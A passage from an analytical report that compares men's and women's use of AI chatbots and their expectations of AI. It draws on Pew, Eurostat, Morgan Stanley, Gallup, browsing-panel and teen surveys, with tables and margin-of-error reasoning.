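| 2026 synthesis, various dates | 47.8% | 39.3% | 8.5 | 22% | 29% lower |
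| Pew Research Center, US adults, February 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 6% | 11% lower |
| Finance.ua, Ukrainian workers and students, July 2026 | 59% | 69% | −10 | −14% | 55% higher |

Much of the difference comes from when the surveys were done. Women's odds of using AI were at least a third lower than men's in both surveys from 2024, but much closer to men's in the EU in 2025 and the United States in 2026. The overall rates in the 2026 synthesis combine surveys from several years, so they overstate the current gap if the gap has since narrowed. Its figure of 16% for surveys since early 2025 is a fairer comparison with Pew's latest survey. If half of men use AI, a relative gap of 16% puts women's rate at 43%, a gap of 7 percentage points. Pew's best estimate is a gap of 3 points, with a margin of error that extends to about 6, so the remaining disagreement is modest.

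The United States may also have a smaller gap than the average country. Worldwide averages from OpenAI's data and from a synthesis of surveys could differ even if every underlying figure were correct, because they weight countries differently. OpenAI's total weights each country by its number of ChatGPT users, while in a synthesis of surveys a country's influence depends on how many people researchers have surveyed there and how the analysts weight the studies.

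They also cover different products. If there are equal numbers of men and women in the population, a relative gap of 16% implies that women are about 46% of all AI users, while OpenAI estimates that they are just over half of ChatGPT's users. Both can be right if men are more likely to use other tools, as Pew found in the United States.

Surveys of AI at work can miss women who use it only in private, and private use is more common than use at work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. On average, 34% used generative AI for their jobs and 51% used it outside work. If women take up AI at home sooner than at work, a survey like Henseke's will show a gap that Pew's broader question does not. In Ukraine, though, questions about work do not show men ahead.

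The size of the gap also depends on who is sampled. The syntheses include specialised groups such as scientists and entrepreneurs, whereas Pew and Eurostat try to represent whole populations. The most recent Pew and Eurostat surveys show gaps of 3 to 5 percentage points, well below the 8.5 points in the 2026 synthesis. These surveys are the better guide to adoption in the United States and the EU, but they do not cover most of the other countries in the synthesis. Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025, so its survey cannot yet show whether the European gap is closing. It plans to update its figures in April 2027.

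## How much men and women use AI, and for what

Nearly equal shares of American men and women now use chatbots, but men use them more often. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 27% of men and 20% of women used one every day. The margin of error on this 7-point gap is about 2.7 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

| Chatbot use | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 27% | 20% |
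| Less than daily | 23% | 27% |
| Not at all | 50% | 53% |

Among chatbot users, 54% of men and 43% of women use one daily. Counting non-users too, men's odds of daily use are 48% higher than women's, while their odds of any use are only 13% higher. If men's odds of daily use were also 13% higher, about 25% of all women would be daily users.

Women may use chatbots less often partly because more of them are beginners. If adoption grew as Pew's two surveys suggest, at least 40% of the women who used chatbots in 2026 had never used one by 2024, compared with at least 22% of the men. Experienced users seem to find more uses for AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that American workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more work tasks, on average, than newer users in the same occupation. They acknowledge that some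 of this difference may arise because the keenest people start first. If experience itself leads people to use AI more, the gap in daily use should narrow as women gain experience. That could take years. American women still went online less often than men in 2005, five years after the gap in internet access had closed.

### Which chatbots they use

Men and women are equally likely to use ChatGPT, but men are more likely to use most of its competitors.

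| Chatbot | Men | Women | Percentage-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 29% | 20% | 9 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| Meta AI | 13% | 15% | −2 |
| Grok (xAI) | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9% | 4% | 5 |
| Character.ai | 4% | 2% | 2 |

Men who use any chatbot use an average of 2.6 of these products, and women who do use 2.2 (the sum of each column divided by the share who use any chatbot). The remaining gap in adoption comes from people who use only ChatGPT's competitors, about 6% of men and 3% of women.

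If the population has equal numbers of men and women, Pew's percentages imply that women are half of ChatGPT's American users but only about 31% of Claude's. Web-traffic estimates for late 2022 to May 2024 put women at 42% of ChatGPT's users and 31.2% of Anthropic's visitors. The comparison is rough, because Pew rounds its percentages and the two sources cover different populations, but it suggests that the gap has closed for ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, and not for some of the others.

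### What they use them for

Pew Research Center also asked what people use chatbots for. Its percentages are shares of all adults, so they partly reflect men's slightly higher adoption rate. The last two columns of the table remove this effect by dividing each percentage by the share of that sex who use chatbots.

| Purpose | All men | All women | Male users | Female users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
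| Searching for information | 45% | 39% | 90% | 83% |
| Fun or entertainment | 28% | 22% | 56% | 47% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 23% | 48% | 49% |
| Medical advice | 21% | 19% | 42% | 40% |
| Diet or fitness information | 20% | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| News | 15% | 12% | 30% | 26% |
| Emotional support or advice | 8% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Companionship | 4% | 4% | 8% | 9% |

Men and women mostly use chatbots for the same things. Small differences among all adults in use for medical advice, diet and images disappear when only chatbot users are compared, but men remain more likely to use chatbots for searching and for fun. Emotional support is the only purpose for which women are clearly more likely to use them, by 3 points among all adults (with a margin of error of about 2 points) and by 7 points among users.

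Men are more likely than women to use AI to get news, as they were with the early internet. Women were more likely than men to look up health information on the early internet, but they are not more likely to ask a chatbot for medical advice.

These questions record whether someone uses a chatbot for a given purpose, but not how often. Men's lead in daily use could therefore come from using chatbots for more purposes, using them more often for the same purposes, or both.

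People also use AI without opening a chatbot. In the same survey, 63% of men and 57% of women said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. So at least 13% of men and at least 10% of women must read these summaries without using chatbots. Women were more likely than men to own a smartwatch (40% against 34%), and men and women were about equally likely to own other devices that use AI, such as smart speakers and robot vacuums.

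### Whether chatbots help

Men are more likely than women to think that chatbots help them get things done. Pew Research Center found that 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity at least a little. The differences were smaller for how informed people felt (30% against 26%), their creativity (23% against 19%) and their happiness (9% against 7%). The same share of men and women, 6%, said chatbots helped their relationships.

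Men's more frequent use explains only part of the 10-point gap between the shares of men and women who say chatbots help their productivity. Suppose 90% of daily users of both sexes report this benefit. Then about 47% of the men who use chatbots less often must also report it for the total among men to reach 35%. If women answered at the same rates as men who use chatbots equally often, 31% of all women would report a benefit. The actual figure is 25%, so 6 of the 10 points remain unexplained. Even if all daily users reported a benefit, more than 4 points would remain unexplained.

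The rest could come from what people use chatbots for. Women are less likely to have a paid job, and someone who drafts reports with ChatGPT has more reason to mention productivity than someone who asks it for advice about a friend. Men may also judge the same benefit more generously than women do, as they did their own internet skills in the 2000s. The survey cannot separate these possibilities because it measures people's beliefs about their productivity, not how much work they finish.

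### Survey answers and browsing records

The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) compares what people say about their use of AI with what they do on their computers. The centre, part of Harvard University, combined a survey with browsing records and an analysis of more than 78,000 American news articles about AI. The survey covered 5,403 American adults, according to IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026). The browsing records came from the National Internet Observatory, a research project that pays volunteers to install software that logs their online activity.

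In the survey reported in *Men Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Yildirim, 2026), women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI and less likely to use it regularly. Men used it more often both at work and in their personal lives. The browsing records showed no statistically significant difference between the shares of men and women who had ever used AI, but among AI users, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools, compared with 2.9% for women.

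Men use AI more intensively in both the survey and the browsing records, but the two sources differ on whether men are more likely to have used it at all. One possible reason is that the browsing panel is not representative of the population. In *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, Quintana Mathé compared the panel in 2024 with the American population. Only 7% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% nationally, and 17% had no education beyond high school, compared with 38%. Many were professional survey takers. If the gap between men and women is widest among older people, as in Italy, a panel with so few of them will understate it. For example, if men were 20 points ahead among people aged 65 or over and level with women at younger ages, the gap would be 4.4 points in the whole population but only 1.4 points in the panel.

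The survey did not use a random sample either. It was part of the Civic Health and Institutions Project (CHIP50). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) describes another of the project's surveys, which recruited volunteers online, set quotas for age, gender and race in each state, and weighted the answers to match the population on traits including education. As in Pew's survey, weighting may not fully correct for a shortage of people who dislike technology.

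The panel may also be too small to detect a modest gap. The National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* reports 2,000 to 3,000 active participants. With records from 2,500 people and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between men and women would be about 4 points. A true gap of 3 points, like Pew's best estimate, would usually not be statistically significant.

The records also miss some AI use. According to Quintana Mathé, the desktop software works only in browsers based on Chromium, such as Chrome, and the project records phones separately. The National Internet Observatory's *Browser Extension Guide* adds that the software collects nothing in private windows. Between January and mid-September 2024, 31.4% of active participants visited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. That is slightly below the 33% of all adults who told Pew that year they had used a chatbot,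 even though the panel is younger and better educated than the population.

Unrecorded AI use can explain the disagreement only if the records leave out more male AI users than female ones. This could happen if more men use AI only on an employer's computer or in coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision and often run outside the browser. If instead more women use AI only on their phones, the records make the gap in ever having used AI look too wide.

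People may also describe their use inaccurately. A woman who tried ChatGPT once may tell a survey that she has never used AI, even though her visit appears in the usage records. Men were more likely than women to claim to recognise AI executives whom the researchers had invented, so they may also exaggerate their AI use, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

The most likely explanation is that a small gap in adoption exists and that the panel is too small and too familiar with technology to show it. The difference in browsing time is more informative, because it supports Pew's finding on daily use without relying on people's memories. It still has weaknesses:

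- The figures are shares of browsing time, not amounts of time. If women who use AI browsed 59% longer than men who do, both would spend the same number of minutes on it.
- A few heavy users could produce the difference. If 95 of 100 men spent 2.9% of their browsing time on AI tools and the other five spent 37%, the average for men would be 4.6%.
- The National Internet Observatory measures the time between opening one page and moving to the next, so it may count a chatbot left open while someone does something else. In 2024, participants spent an average of 86 minutes on ChatGPT on the days they visited it, which seems too long to be all active use.

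### Use at work

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard conducted the Danish study that Henseke cites, which found a 16-point gap between men and women in similar jobs. They worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 18,000 workers between November 2023 and January 2024, and linked the answers to official records of each worker's earnings, education and work history. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals “staggering” gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*, reports that 41% of the workers had used ChatGPT for their jobs, with use ranging from 12% among financial advisers to 65% among marketing professionals and journalists.

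Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether workers held back from using ChatGPT because they didn't know how much time it could save. Telling a random selection of workers about the time savings did not significantly change how likely they were to use it. Many workers instead said that employers' restrictions or a need for training held them back. Humlum told Dolan that the results described only ChatGPT's first year and that the inequalities could later narrow or widen.

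More recent American figures show a smaller gap in whether people use AI at work. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 40% of employed men and 35% of employed women used chatbots for work tasks, so men's odds of using them were 24% higher. The Danish study's 16-point gap, around an average of 41%, would make men's odds nearly twice women's. The difference between the two results does not measure a trend, because the Danish study covered only highly exposed occupations and compared workers with similar tasks. But the smaller American gap is consistent with the narrowing that Bick and his co-authors found by late 2025.

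Men's lead over women is larger in the time they say AI saves them than in how many use it. In the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults, of whom 20,275 had some kind of paid work. Among those workers, 38% of men and 27% of women used AI for work at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. This 11-point gap is close to the 10-point gap Pew found in reported productivity benefits, although the two surveys recruited people differently and asked different questions. Both gaps are about twice the 5-point gap Pew found in using chatbots at work.

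Differences between industries probably account for some of the gap in time saved. Lazer and colleagues found that 74% of workers in information and technology saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance, where most workers are women. But technology firms employ too few people to explain the whole gap. If men and women worked only in these two industries and saved time at the same rate within each, the percentage of men working in technology would have to be 23 points higher than the percentage of women to produce an 11-point gap. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, men were also more likely to report training and encouragement at work.

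Occupations vary even more than industries. Bick and colleagues pooled four surveys of American workers from August 2025 to May 2026 and compared each occupation's adoption rate with the rate they would expect from its job exposure. Some of the largest shortfalls were in office jobs held mostly by women:

| Occupation | Expected adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
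| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that rules on confidential data, standardised procedures and a lack of technical skills may hold these workers back. Many of the occupations that exceed expectations are mostly male, such as information security analysts (85% against an expected 57%), but some are mostly female, including special education teachers (71% against 39%).

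Within occupations, a worker's sex says little about whether that person uses AI. When Bick and colleagues tried to predict whether a worker would use AI for a given task, the task alone explained 11.2% of the variation. Adding the worker's sex, age, race and education raised this to only 12.7%, while allowing for all lasting differences between individuals raised it to 44.0%. This result is compatible with a gender gap, because even a clear difference between two groups explains little of the variation between individuals. With equal numbers of men and women and rates of 40% and 35%, sex explains only about 0.3% of the variation in who uses AI:

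0.025² ÷ (0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.003

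## What men and women expect from AI

American women are much less likely than American men to expect AI to do good. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center asked what effect people thought AI would have on them personally and on society over the next 20 years.

| Expected effect | Positive | Negative | Equally positive and negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On them personally: men | 29% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
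| On them personally: women | 17% | 33% | 27% | 22% |
| On society: men | 22% | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| On society: women | 11% | 43% | 31% | 15% |

Men were almost evenly divided on whether AI would affect them positively or negatively, while about twice as many women expected a negative effect as a positive one. Net sentiment about personal effects was +2 among men and −16 among women. Both sexes were 16 points more negative about AI's effect on society, with net sentiment of −14 among men and −32 among women. Women were 18 points more negative than men on both questions.

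### Optimism and alarm

Men and women differed more in optimism than in pessimism. Women were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely than men to give a positive answer, but only 6 to 7 points more likely to give a negative one. Men's odds of expecting a positive effect were 2.0 times women's for the effect on themselves and 2.3 times for the effect on society, while women's odds of expecting a negative effect were only about 1.3 times men's on either question.

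Part of the gap in optimism reflects greater uncertainty among women. On the personal question, the share of positive answers was 12 points lower among women than men. Half of that difference went to negative answers and half to "not sure". Among people who gave an opinion, 35% of men and 22% of women expected a positive effect on themselves, while 33% of men and 43% of women expected a negative one. The gaps in optimism and pessimism are therefore much closer in size when the unsure are left out, at 13 and 10 points.

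Some of women's extra uncertainty may come from how they answer surveys. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) quizzed Americans on six everyday uses of AI. On each question, women were more likely than men to choose "not sure". Earlier research on scientific and political knowledge found the same pattern. If men tend to guess when women say they are unsure, some of the men who made a forecast about AI were no more certain than the women who declined to.

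The gaps between men and women in positive and negative answers all exceed their margins of error of about 3 points, so chance does not explain them. It is less certain that the gap in positive answers is larger than the gap in negative answers. The two gaps would be equal if the same share of men and women gave either a positive or a negative answer. On the personal question, 56% of men and 50% of women did so, a difference clearly outside its margin of about 3 points. On the question about society, 58% of men and 54% of women did, a difference only just outside the margin.

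Women's greater alarm about AI shows more clearly in their views on how fast it is developing. Pew Research Center found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Only 14% of women thought the pace was about right, compared with 23% of men, and hardly any women or men wanted it to go faster. Similar shares were unsure (17% of women and 15% of men), so the gap on this question reflects different opinions rather than a difference in willingness to give one.

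At least 25% of women and 22% of men said AI was advancing too quickly but did not expect it to have a mainly negative effect on society. This follows because far fewer people of each sex expected a mainly negative effect than said AI was advancing too quickly.

### The trend since 2021

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

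Results for men and women come from three of these surveys. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Pew Research Center, 2022) covers November 2021, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center) covers 2024, and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) covers June 2025. In the table, net sentiment is excitement minus concern.

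| Year | More concerned: men | More concerned: women | More excited: men | More excited: women | Net sentiment: men | Net sentiment: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% | 40% | 22% | 13% | −12 | −27 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | 15% | 7% | −31 | −48 |
| 2025 | 45% | 55% | 13% | 8% | −32 | −47 |

Between 2021 and 2025, net sentiment fell by 20 points among both men and women, so the gap stayed at 15 points. Most of the fall among all adults came in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

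The difference between men and women may have shifted from excitement towards concern. Between 2021 and 2025, the gap in excitement narrowed from 9 points to 5, while the gap in concern widened from 6 points to 10. Few people of either sex were still excited by 2025, which limited how large the gap in points could be. Men's odds of being more excited were 1.9 times women's in 2021 and still 1.7 times in 2025. The increase in the concern gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

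This question therefore gives less support to the idea that women mainly lack optimism. That idea fits people's forecasts for the next 20 years better than it fits their current feelings about AI. Someone can worry about AI without predicting that it will do more harm than good.

Pew also changed the wording of the question. In 2021 it first told respondents that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. In June 2026 it gave no such introduction and asked only about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" (Pew Research Center, 2026). The older wording may have made people think of fairly harmless uses, which would exaggerate the rise in concern. The change in wording would distort the gap between men and women only if it affected one sex more than the other.

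The question about personal effects changed more. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked people whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them, without offering "equally" as an answer, and 31% of men and 18% of women expected to benefit. In 2026, Pew offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, and 29% of men and 17% of women expected a positive effect. Most of those who chose the new option seem to be people who would otherwise have been pessimistic or unsure. Among all adults, 43% expected harm in 2024, and 31% expected a negative effect in 2026.

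The wider question asked about AI's effect on "the U.S." in 2024 and on "society" in 2026. The share of optimists among all adults was similar in both years, at 17% in 2024, according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), and 16% in 2026. Women's use of chatbots rose by 19 points over the same period, but the share of women who expected to gain from AI stayed about the same.

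### Doubts that came before chatbots

Women were less enthusiastic than men about technology in general before ChatGPT existed. Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* (2022) reports that in the November 2021 survey, 54% of men and 42% of women thought technology had had a mostly positive effect on society. Another 37% of men and 45% of women thought the good and bad effects were equal, which leaves at most 9% of men and 13% of women who thought the effect was mostly negative. As with the forecasts about AI in 2026, the main difference was that fewer women than men were positive.

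Men and women differed most about machines that could physically hurt someone. Men were more likely than women to think driverless cars were a good idea for society (37% against 17%), to want to ride in one (46% against 27%) and to expect them to reduce deaths and injuries on the road (49% against 30%). Women were more likely than men to be concerned about AI diagnosing medical problems (43% against 27%).

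Pew Research Center found that gender still made a difference to views of AI and technology after it controlled for party, education, race and ethnicity, so the fact that women are more likely to vote Democratic does not explain the gap. Party itself made almost no difference to concern about AI in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

How often men and women encounter AI does not explain much of the gap either. Kennedy and colleagues found that 42% of people who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it less than several times a week and 45% of those in between. Men interacted with it more often. But if men and women who interacted with AI equally often had been equally concerned, about 50% of men and 51% of women would have been more concerned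 than excited. The actual figures were 45% and 55%, so how often they interacted with AI accounts for less than 2 points of the 10-point gap.

In the same survey, women were less likely than men to say that people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is (17% against 26%), so women's doubts about AI do not seem to come from thinking it unimportant. Men were more willing to let AI help with their daily activities at least a little (78% against 68%). Nearly equal shares of men (62%) and women (60%) wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

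### Morgan Stanley's polls

Polls by the investment bank Morgan Stanley found an even wider gap in 2026. In late September, the bank asked 2,000 consumers whether their overall perception of AI was positive or negative. Net sentiment was +30 among men and −1 among women (Peck, 2026, *Women don't like AI. They have reasons*, Axios). Women's net sentiment had fallen from +6 in the first poll, in April, while men's had stayed roughly steady.

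The 31-point gap is in net sentiment, which subtracts the share of negative answers from the share of positive ones and so counts a difference of opinion twice. If everyone took a side, +30 would mean that 65% of men were positive and 35% negative, and −1 would mean that women were almost evenly split. The share with a positive view would then differ by about 15 points, which is still more than the 11 or 12 points in Pew's questions about the next 20 years.

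The fall in women's net sentiment from +6 to −1 is weak evidence of a change. Each poll included about 1,000 women, so the margin of error is about 6 points on each figure and 8 or 9 points on the change, which is more than the 7-point fall. The gap between men and women in September has a similar margin of error, but it is far too large to be due to chance.

Both sexes were much more positive about AI in Morgan Stanley's poll than in Pew's surveys. The bank asked about people's present view of AI, and someone who finds ChatGPT useful may still fear what AI will do by 2046. Also, if the bank used volunteers from an online panel, as many consumer polls do, they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average American. Peck also reports a wide political divide, with net sentiment of +31 among conservatives and 0 among liberals, although Pew had found Republicans and Democrats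 equally concerned in 2025. The poll is good evidence that men view AI more favourably than women do, but weaker evidence of how favourably either sex views it.

Morgan Stanley also asked the people with negative views for their reasons:

| Reason for a negative view | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly without enough safeguards | 54% | 57% |
| Data privacy | 49% | 39% |
| Not wanting a data centre near their home | 36% | 44% |

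About as many men as women mentioned scams and misinformation. Only people with negative views answered this question, so the margin of error on differences between the sexes is at least 7 points. The difference on safeguards could easily be chance, the difference on data centres is close to that margin, and the difference on privacy exceeds it.

Among people with negative views of AI, men were more likely than women to mention privacy. However, if 35% of men and about 50% of women had a negative view, about 17% of all men and 20% of all women were negative and mentioned privacy. The same calculation for data centres gives 13% of men and 22% of women. Because more women had a negative view, every objection in the table was at least as common among women overall as among men.

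Pew Research Center's 2024 results suggest that men and women have largely the same worries about AI. When Pew asked all respondents how concerned they were about specific problems, such as job losses, bias and the misuse of data, most differences between the sexes were minimal. The main exception was the loss of human connection, about which 63% of women and 52% of men were highly concerned. The Shorenstein Center's survey found broader differences in feeling, with women trusting AI less and being more anxious about it.

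### Other countries

The gap exists outside the United States, but not clearly everywhere. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. *How People Around the World View AI* reports that a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned in "some countries", including the United Kingdom (47% of women and 32% of men).

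The 15-point gender gap in Britain is wider than the 10-point gap in the US in June 2025. It is also as wide as the gap between older and younger people in Britain. According to the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, 46% of people aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 31% of those aged 18 to 34.

Accounts of the survey differ on how widespread the gap is. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) describes men "across the globe" as more likely to be excited about AI, and the Economics Observatory calls gender differences common. Pew Research Center is more cautious, reporting differences by age in most of the 25 countries, by education in about half, and by gender only in some. Women were therefore probably measurably more concerned than men in fewer than half of the countries.

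Men and women may still have differed in the other countries. National samples are often too small to detect a modest gap, especially where few people are worried. Axios reports that only 16% of South Korean adults were more concerned than excited. If South Korean women's odds of being mainly concerned were 1.5 times men's, as they were in the United States, about 19% of women and 13% of men would be mainly concerned. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, that gap would barely exceed the margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so many such surveys would miss it. South Korea could therefore have as large a relative gap as the United States and still not appear in Pew's list.

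## What teenage girls and boys do with AI and think of it

American girls and boys are equally likely to use chatbots, but girls are less likely to expect AI to be good for them or for society. Pew Research Center notes that its surveys of adults show the same gap. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the main evidence, a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted from September 25 to October 9, 2025. The polling firm Ipsos reached the teenagers through parents in its online panel, which it recruits mainly by randomly sampling home addresses.

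### What they use

Pew asked teenagers whether they ever used a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, report that 63% of boys and 64% of girls did. Boys and girls also mostly used the same products:

| Chatbot | Boys | Girls | Percentage-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59% | 58% | 1 |
| Gemini | 24% | 22% | 2 |
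| Meta AI | 21% | 19% | 2 |
| Copilot | 15% | 14% | 1 |
| Character.ai | 8% | 10% | −2 |
| Claude | 4% | 2% | 2 |

Among adults, men were 9 percentage points ahead of women in using both Gemini and Copilot. Men who used any chatbot used an average of 2.4 of these six products, compared with 2.1 for women. The averages for teenagers were 2.1 for boys and 2.0 for girls.

Looking up information was the most common use of chatbots (57% of all teenagers), followed by schoolwork (54%) and fun (47%). Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or emotional support (12%). Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks. One reason may be that nearly all teenagers have homework, whereas men and women often have different jobs.

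Surveys differ on whether boys use chatbots more often than girls. About three in ten teenagers in Pew's survey used one every day, and Faverio and Sidoti report differences in daily use by race and age but none by gender. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gender difference. The researchers, from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. Among the Americans, 42% of boys and 30% of girls used chatbots daily, and 48% of boys and 28% of girls said AI was moderately or very important in their daily lives.

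Bickham and colleagues included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, but this does not explain the gap, because almost equal shares of boys and girls use chatbots. If Pew's adoption rates are right, the results imply that about 26% of all American boys and 19% of all girls are daily users, almost the same as the 27% of men and 20% of women in Pew's survey of adults. A survey of Pew's size would miss a true gap of 7 points more than one time in four, so the two studies may not conflict.

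*The AI Paradox* (2026), by the polling company Gallup, found a smaller difference in the same direction. Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 between February 24 and March 4, 2026, and found that 54% of males and 50% of females used AI at least weekly. The margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the result is also compatible with equal use. Together, the three surveys suggest that boys probably use chatbots somewhat more often than girls, although just as many girls use them.

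Bickham and colleagues also found that American teenage boys were more likely than girls to use chatbots frequently for research (65% against 57%), creating content (45% against 28%) and role-play (40% against 23%). Boys were also more likely to see a chatbot as a potential friend (46% against 33%). Among adults, by contrast, Pew found women slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support and equally likely to use them for companionship.

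### What they expect

Pew asked the teenagers whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both, and then asked the same about its impact on them personally. They could also say they were not sure. Pew gave adults the same choices in February 2026, so the results are fairly comparable:

| Expect a positive effect | Male | Female | Percentage-point gap | Odds ratio, male to female |
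|---|---|---|---|---|
| On them personally: teenagers | 41% | 30% | 11 | 1.6 |
| On them personally: adults | 29% | 17% | 12 | 2.0 |
| On society: teenagers | 35% | 27% | 8 | 1.5 |
| On society: adults | 22% | 11% | 11 | 2.3 |

The margin of error on each gap between boys and girls is about 6 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce either gap, but their exact size is uncertain. Girls and boys were both more optimistic than adults of the same sex. Girls were about as likely as adult men to expect AI to benefit them personally.

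Among all teenagers, 15% expected AI to have a negative effect on them and 26% expected it to have one on society. Pew did not publish these figures separately for boys and girls, so the girls who were not optimistic may have been pessimistic, undecided or expecting equal good and bad. Among adults, half of the gap in optimism about personal effects came from women who were unsure.

Boys also rated some of AI's present abilities more highly than girls did. According to Pew Research Center, they were more likely to think that AI would do better than people at customer service (36% against 27%), driving (27% against 19%) and teaching a skill (37% against 31%). Boys and girls did not differ on whether AI would be better at diagnosing illness, writing a song or deciding whom to hire.

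Gallup's survey also found that 34% of all respondents thought it very likely that AI designed to complete tasks faster would make learning more difficult in the future. Gallup reports that males were much less likely than females to give this answer, but does not state the percentages. This worry is common among teenagers who are pessimistic about AI. Among those in Pew's survey who expected AI to harm society, McClain and colleagues found that 34% gave overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity as their main reason, and 25% gave job losses.

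### Whether the gap fades among the young

The gap among adults may exist because older women have had less to do with technology than men of the same age. If this were the main reason, the gap should be small among teenagers, because girls today are familiar with technology. Faverio and Sidoti found that 41% of girls and 37% of boys were online almost constantly, which is not a significant difference.

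Girls don't seem to know less about AI than boys, either. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Boys were more likely than girls to say they knew a lot about how AI works (25% against 15%), but they were no better at judging whether statements about it were true. Boys and girls used AI at similar rates.

Yet teenage girls were 11 points less likely than boys to expect AI to affect them positively, close to the 12-point gap among adults. Even allowing for the margin of error, the gap among teenagers is at least 5 points. So older women's distance from technology cannot be the main reason for the gap in opinion, at least on this question.

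The results for society are less clear, because the gap looks smaller among teenagers than among adults when measured in odds. If girls' odds of expecting a positive effect on society had been as far below boys' as women's were below men's, 19% of girls would have expected one. In fact 27% did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For personal effects, the same calculation gives 26% of girls; the actual figure was 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Distance from technology may explain part of the adult gap in views about society, but a substantial gap remains without it.

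Differences in how often boys and girls use AI are also too small to explain much of the gap in optimism about its personal effects. Gallup found that 44% of daily users were excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never used it. If 7 in every 100 girls went from never using AI to using it daily, and became as excited as other daily users, the share of girls who were excited would rise by only about 3 points. If optimism about personal effects varies with use to a similar extent, a 7-point gap in daily use would account for at most about a quarter of the 11-point gap in optimism.

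*Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes a later Common Sense survey in which 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of those users enjoyed it "a lot".

The test has two weaknesses, however. Pew's respondents didn't really grow up with chatbots, since they were already about 10 to 14 years old when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. They may also have picked up some of their opinions from older people. McClain and colleagues report that 74% of teenagers' fathers and 64% of their mothers were comfortable with their child using chatbots for fun. Gallup found that school students whose parents used AI often were much more likely to use it often themselves. Neither result shows that girls learn their doubts from their mothers. If they do, older women's views could affect the gap among teenagers even though girls use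 AI as much as boys.

In a Common Sense Media survey, 91% of boys and 90% of girls aged 9 to 12 who used AI used it for fun. Among teenage users, 94% of boys and 80% of girls did. The teenage gap may shrink as the younger children grow up, or a gap may open during adolescence in every generation. One survey isn't enough to tell which, and this question measured how children use AI rather than what they expect from it.

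### Missing teenagers

Pew could survey only teenagers whose parents agreed. In 449 of the 2,067 eligible households (22%), the parent did not let Ipsos contact their child, and in another 157 the teenager did not start or finish the survey. Parents who dislike AI may have been more likely to refuse, in which case the survey probably makes teenagers look more optimistic about AI than they are.

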